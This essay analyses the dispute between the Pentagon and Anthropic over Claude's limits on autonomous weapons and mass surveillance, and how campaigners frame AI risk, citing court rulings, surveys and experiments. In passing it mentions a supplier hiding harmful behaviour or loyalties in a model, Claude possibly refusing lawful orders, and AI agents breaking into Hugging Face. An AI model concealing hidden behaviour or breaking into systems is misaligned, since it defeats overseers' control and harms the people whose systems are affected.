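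The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

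### The reasons each side gave

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Both are ordinary risks, since existing law covers them, though imperfectly.

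Other reasons were about power. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on democratic governments' use of AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He has also warned that a drone army could give too few people control of too much force, with no soldiers who might refuse an order. None of these reasons involves human extinction, and such a concentration of power would be existential only if it permanently closed off most of humanity's future.

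The Pentagon's main practical argument was that a commander has to know whether a system will work. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no sign that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations, and Amodei said that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. But even a narrow exception procedure would be a problem if it applied during a battle, because an officer facing incoming missiles may have no time for a phone call. Thayer (2026), who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, criticises Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving the commander's uncertainty too little weight.

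The Pentagon also had an argument about power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". This claim is serious despite the insults around it, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

| Reason | Side | Kind of risk |
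|---|---|---|
| Claude might kill the wrong people | Anthropic | Ordinary |
| Claude might collect too much about Americans | Anthropic | Ordinary |
| Surveillance could support totalitarian rule | Anthropic | Power concentration, existential if permanent and wide enough |
| A few people could control a drone army | Anthropic | Power concentration, existential on the same condition |
| Claude might refuse a lawful task during an operation | Pentagon | Ordinary |
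| A supplier might hide harmful behaviour in a model | Pentagon | Ordinary if it is sabotage, power concentration if it serves a takeover |
| Executives could overrule elected leaders | Pentagon | Power concentration |

The worry about hidden behaviour resembles the concern about hidden loyalties in Davidson and colleagues' work on coups. It deserves attention, though nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did anything of the kind. Because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, the argument supports inspecting every supplier's models and gives little reason to exclude one supplier.

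The ordinary reasons on both sides are partly about error rates, so tests could narrow the disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude chose an unlawful target in 0.5% of attacks and refused 0.5% of lawful orders. Over 2,000 attacks and 2,000 orders, that would mean:

0.005 × 2,000 = 10 unlawful attacks

0.005 × 2,000 = 10 wrongly refused orders

People would be arguing about the same figures, even if they disagreed about whether ten of either is acceptable. But testing Claude cannot show whether a company or a government should have the power to decide.

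The Pentagon's answer to much of this was that "all lawful uses" already excludes illegal surveillance and unlawful killing. Anthropic replied that the law has fallen behind. For example, American agencies can buy location data that police would need a warrant to demand. A defender of the Pentagon could answer, rightly in principle, that Congress should then change the law and that a company has no mandate to do it by contract. But until Congress acts, the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Anthropic's terms have a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and the company would want a say in that.

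### Doom, state control and selective ethics

Some commentators on the dispute hold that the danger is real but has nothing to do with doom. An agency can already use a language model to compile profiles of millions of people, and a badly tested weapon can kill a family without any superintelligence. This view is correct for the ordinary reasons in the table. It also has a practical advantage, because officials who find talk of extinction absurd may still listen to an argument about faulty targeting. The view goes too far if "doom" includes a permanent dictatorship, which surveillance and weapons that always follow orders could help sustain.

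Others blame the AI companies' warnings. They argue that by repeatedly announcing that their products could be catastrophically dangerous, the companies give the state grounds to take control, since no government leaves nuclear weapons to private firms. The argument has some merit, because a court can more easily defer to the government when the risks are more serious. Katsas called both the technology's power and its potential for misuse obvious. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance "the competing risks".

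But Michael's memo bases Anthropic's exclusion on the contract terms, the alleged approval role, the company's public statements and the question about the overseas operation. The Pentagon did not rely on warnings of catastrophe. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was based on Claude's usefulness. A government at war would probably have wanted unrestricted access to a good model even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A warning that AI is too dangerous for a company to control alone also applies to a president.

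The charge that Anthropic's ethics are selective is harder to answer. The surveillance limit protects Americans, but the company let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The weapons limit covers lethal autonomous warfare, so software that ranks targets for an officer to approve may fall outside it. RedState says that Anthropic also allowed weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

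Whether this is inconsistent depends on the reason for the limits. If Anthropic's concern is privacy as a human right, protecting only Americans makes little sense, because foreigners have that right too. If the concern is that a government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove, that limit is easier to defend, since spying on foreigners does little to keep a president in office. The same reasoning would justify allowing many foreign operations while refusing a drone army that could be turned on voters at home. But it would do little to answer the family of a civilian killed abroad after a mistaken AI recommendation, because their complaint is about the law of war.

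The Pentagon's account of its reasons has also varied. The memo described Anthropic as a hostile party that might tamper with its own software. On CNBC on 20 November, Michael said the company was a risk "just because, frankly," it would not do what the Pentagon needed. He mentioned limits on battlefield management and weapons development, neither of which was one of the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop. His claim about weapons development conflicts with RedState's account. He may have been describing different terms of service, or the disagreement may have grown since March. If Anthropic does forbid such common military work, the Pentagon's practical case is stronger than it was in court, and the two original limits explain less of the dispute.

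### When the reasons come apart

Because the limits rested on several reasons, people with little else in common could support them. Fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic in the D.C. case, including briefs from retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Many of these people would never agree on the probability of an existential catastrophe, but supporting the limits didn't require them to.

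The drawback is that the reasons could later support different policies. Suppose tests in a few years showed that Claude chose targets more accurately than soldiers. The argument from unreliability would then favour lifting the limit on autonomous weapons. But the argument about a drone army would be stronger, because reliable machines can replace more of the people who might refuse an order. A general who had spent years improving the software to meet Anthropic's first objection could reasonably feel cheated if the company then raised the second. Anthropic could avoid this by stating which test results would satisfy it and which objections no test could remove.

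The remedies also differ. Testing and human review of each target would help prevent mistakes but would do little about an army under one person's control. That problem requires several independent officials with the power to refuse. A supplier's contract can't create those officials, and a government can avoid its terms by buying from another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's reasons for the limits had little effect on whether it counted as a risk. The majority's reading could also cover safeguards against far worse abuses. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Such training also changes what a model will do for its user, so a secretary of war might call it manipulation. To exclude the product, he would still have to find in writing that doing so was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.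 But if he were among the plotters, he would be making that finding about a safeguard meant to stop him.

Lin's ruling gives a company more protection, but only for its right to criticise the government without punishment. Neither court held that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits. A law against the two uses would be firmer than any contract, since it would bind every supplier and every agency it named. It would also meet Hegseth's objection to unelected executives, because elected legislators would have set the limit. The Pentagon could keep its preferred wording, "all lawful uses", because that would no longer include either use.

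## How should these risks be described to the public?

A law that limits military AI needs voters and legislators who care about the subject, so campaigners have to decide which danger to talk about first. Some want to speak openly about human extinction and refuse to substitute lesser issues. Others would start with harms that people can already see, such as civilian deaths and mass surveillance. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* combined the two approaches by presenting small drones that hunt individuals as weapons of mass destruction.

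### Leading with extinction

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on the book's website, Soares advises people who share this fear not to hide it behind talk of job losses or chatbots that help terrorists.

Soares's first reason is honesty. When people argue about an issue they consider secondary, they tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He also thinks speakers don't need to hide their main concern. He recalls dinners where other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. He adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would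 not stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to introduce people to that subject through easier ones. Soares accepts that the issues overlap a little and that campaigners can build support by pointing this out.

The argument from honesty is the best of these, but it supports saying what one believes, not any particular message. A lawyer who thinks civilian deaths are the main problem with targeting software is being honest when she says so. An analyst who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would mislead people by saying that everyone will die.

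The claim about how well the message is received is weaker, because officials who discuss superintelligence with Soares are probably more open to it than most. His website also prints a comment from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. His comment shows that a sceptic can take a warning seriously, though publishers don't print comments from readers who were unmoved.

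With military AI, this strategy can also lead to the wrong policy. Soares is worried about AI that nobody can control, and such an AI might not need armed robots. If voters hear "extinction" and demand a ban on drones, the ban would do little to reduce that danger. A government that hears the same word may decide that it has to build the most powerful AI before its rivals do.

### Starting with harms people can see

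Some advocates of this approach think that warnings of extinction do damage. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

Others fear extinction themselves but think that warning about it is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same reasons apply to AI.

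In an October 2025 test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages chosen at random. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall, and even among people aged 18 to 24 they ranked only fourth of the six themes.

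This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. The result therefore doesn't show that talk of extinction puts people off. It also doesn't show that talk of present military harms would do better, because the six themes didn't include surveillance or civilian deaths in war. The test took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Campaigners can now describe a real incident when they talk about loss of control, which may make the danger less abstract.

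In an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues looked for groups that were both worried about AI and politically active. One group, which they call "World Guardians", is fairly affluent, slightly older than average and socially progressive. Of them, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in warfare, so military AI may be a better subject for some audiences than you would expect from the ranking of themes.

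Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules written for everyday harms will later help against catastrophes. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require safety tests and independent audits of chatbots, and the same auditors could later examine models for more dangerous abilities. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators might stop at age limits. Civilian rules also often exempt armies, as the EU's AI Act does. Parents' demands for safer chatbots may therefore lead to audits that never cover targeting programs, unless someone also asks for rules on the armed forces.

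Talking only about present harms can also mislead people. Someone who has heard only about mistaken strikes may think more accurate weapons would solve the problem, but greater accuracy would also make a drone army more useful to a dictator.

### The *Slaughterbots* film

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute. His research centre, CHAI, dates its release to 12 November 2017 in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017). The first formal United Nations talks on limiting autonomous weapons took place that month. In the nearly eight-minute film, a company boss shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and blows a hole in a mannequin's head. Later, according to Common Dreams (2017), such drones kill lawmakers and students who campaign for human rights.

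Russell told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder 2017) he feared that a weapon without an operator could kill any number of people, much as a computer program can repeat one step a billion times. A very senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films, but that had never been his concern. He did not want to ban all military AI, and he named intelligence analysis, logistics and missile defence among its good uses.

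The film therefore does not depict extinction, but the danger it shows is much larger than a botched strike. It also helped people picture that danger, and hundreds of thousands had watched it on YouTube within about three weeks.

The film's weakness was its credibility. In an article excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons there, called it "very much science fiction" and said that its polished production hid leaps of logic. In a later exchange published by IEEE Spectrum, he pointed out that small drones are fragile, and that armies would work much harder on defences if states built such drones by the million. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against large swarms. The war in Ukraine has since shown that factories can make enough drones, but nobody has a swarm that could kill on the scale the film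 implies.

The institute released a sequel in 2021. In *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) responded to the criticism that the first film was unrealistic. He said that armies had since used slaughterbots in battle, using the word to mean autonomous weapons that use AI to kill people. A single such weapon used in battle would make his claim true, but it would not show that terrorists could soon carry out mass killings around the world, which is what Scharre doubted. The sequel was more precise about the remedy, backing the Red Cross's call for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

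The choice of which danger to emphasize also affects which weapons a treaty covers. Russell told Crowder that a partial ban might still allow autonomy in submarine warfare and air combat, because the weapons used there are less suited to mass killing. That exception follows from the film's argument, but someone worried about nuclear war might want to restrict autonomous submarines, since they could threaten an enemy's nuclear deterrent.

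### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The editors of *Nature* and other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm happening now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024.

Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real articles in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. All four groups then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

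| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

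"Significant" here means statistically significant after correcting for the testing of many hypotheses, which makes chance findings less likely. Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Every group in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying the claim of distraction "simply is not true". When the University of Zurich announced the study, Emma Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

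She is right to be cautious, because institutions can be distracted even if individuals are not. A ministry that assigns six of its ten AI specialists to superintelligence has four left for everything else, however much the public worries about surveillance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to AI's immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. That is evidence against a large effect, but nobody can observe how much attention those problems would have received without such talk.

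### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that fear can be useful. Fear of nuclear war helped build support for arms control, and they hope fear of autonomous military systems will do the same. They write about accidents, unintended escalation and people who use AI to do great harm, and dismiss the "fantasy" of machines that decide to exterminate humanity.

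Frightened people may also want the weapon for their own side. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

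| | AI supports a decision | A human stays involved | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Recommends evacuation routes | Flies drones that disrupt communications |
| Lethal | Identifies targets for air strikes | Suggests attacks during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and gave the least support to the system that destroys enemy units on its own. Even so, average support for that system fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) The question described a defence system, and support for a weapon sent out to attack might well be lower.

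Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes that went together with support for the six uses combined. They had predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive, but these people were slightly more supportive. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes, age, sex and education. Belief in AI's benefits had a much stronger link, at 0.45, and willingness to use military force came second, at 0.17. For two people who differ by four points on one scale and are otherwise alike, the expected gap in support is:

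Perceived risk: 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 points

Perceived benefit: 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 points

They had also expected that people who reject lethal autonomy on principle would support military AI less in general. The link was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. In an analysis they had not preregistered, these people did object to the fully autonomous lethal system, and the link was about eight times as strong as for the six uses together. People seem to apply the principle to lethal autonomous weapons but not to targeting software or satellite analysis.

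Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations for the surprising result on risk. Some respondents may think that AI is dangerous, but that other countries will use it anyway and their own army therefore needs it. Others may regard AI as important, perhaps because they know more about it, and so rate both its risks and its benefits as high.

The survey results don't show which of these explanations is right. The survey questioned people only once, so it shows an association, but not that warning someone about AI would make them favour military AI. The risk score also combines four fears: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence. Campaigners therefore can't use it to predict the effect of a message about extinction alone. None of the six uses in the survey involved a government watching its own citizens.

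Still, these results mean that campaigners who make military AI sound terrifyingly powerful can't assume that their audience will want less of it. They also need to explain which rule would make people safer and why a rival would keep to it. A film about killer drones may win support for a treaty on them without much changing opinion about targeting software.

### One claim rewritten

Suppose a campaign poster reads: "Killer AI is already slaughtering civilians and pushing us into a nuclear war that will wipe out humanity." The slogan is invented, and it runs together a present harm, a risk factor and an existential outcome. An accurate version needs three sentences:

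1. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, after its operators had chosen the station and its software had chosen the exact point to hit.
2. AI that misleads leaders about an attack, or leaves them less time to decide, could make nuclear war more likely, but nobody knows by how much.
3. Some researchers think a nuclear war could eventually lead to human extinction, while others expect that humanity would survive.

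The first sentence refers to the people who sent the drone instead of "killer AI", so readers can see who is responsible. Investigators can check that claim against wreckage and witness accounts. The sentence also shows that the slogan used one name for two kinds of software, because the program that guided this drone has nothing to do with nuclear warnings.

The second sentence changes "pushing us into" to "could make more likely". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defend this kind of claim, but they offer possible mechanisms and leave estimates of likelihood to later research, so the evidence supports only "could". The third sentence describes a disagreement among researchers where the original stated a certainty.

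Each sentence also supports a different demand. The first is a reason to investigate the strike and punish anyone who broke the law of war, the second to test warning software and give leaders more time, and the third to reduce nuclear arsenals whether or not they involve AI. Any of the three would be honest on a poster with room for only one, but a photograph of the burnt petrol station would not be evidence for the third.
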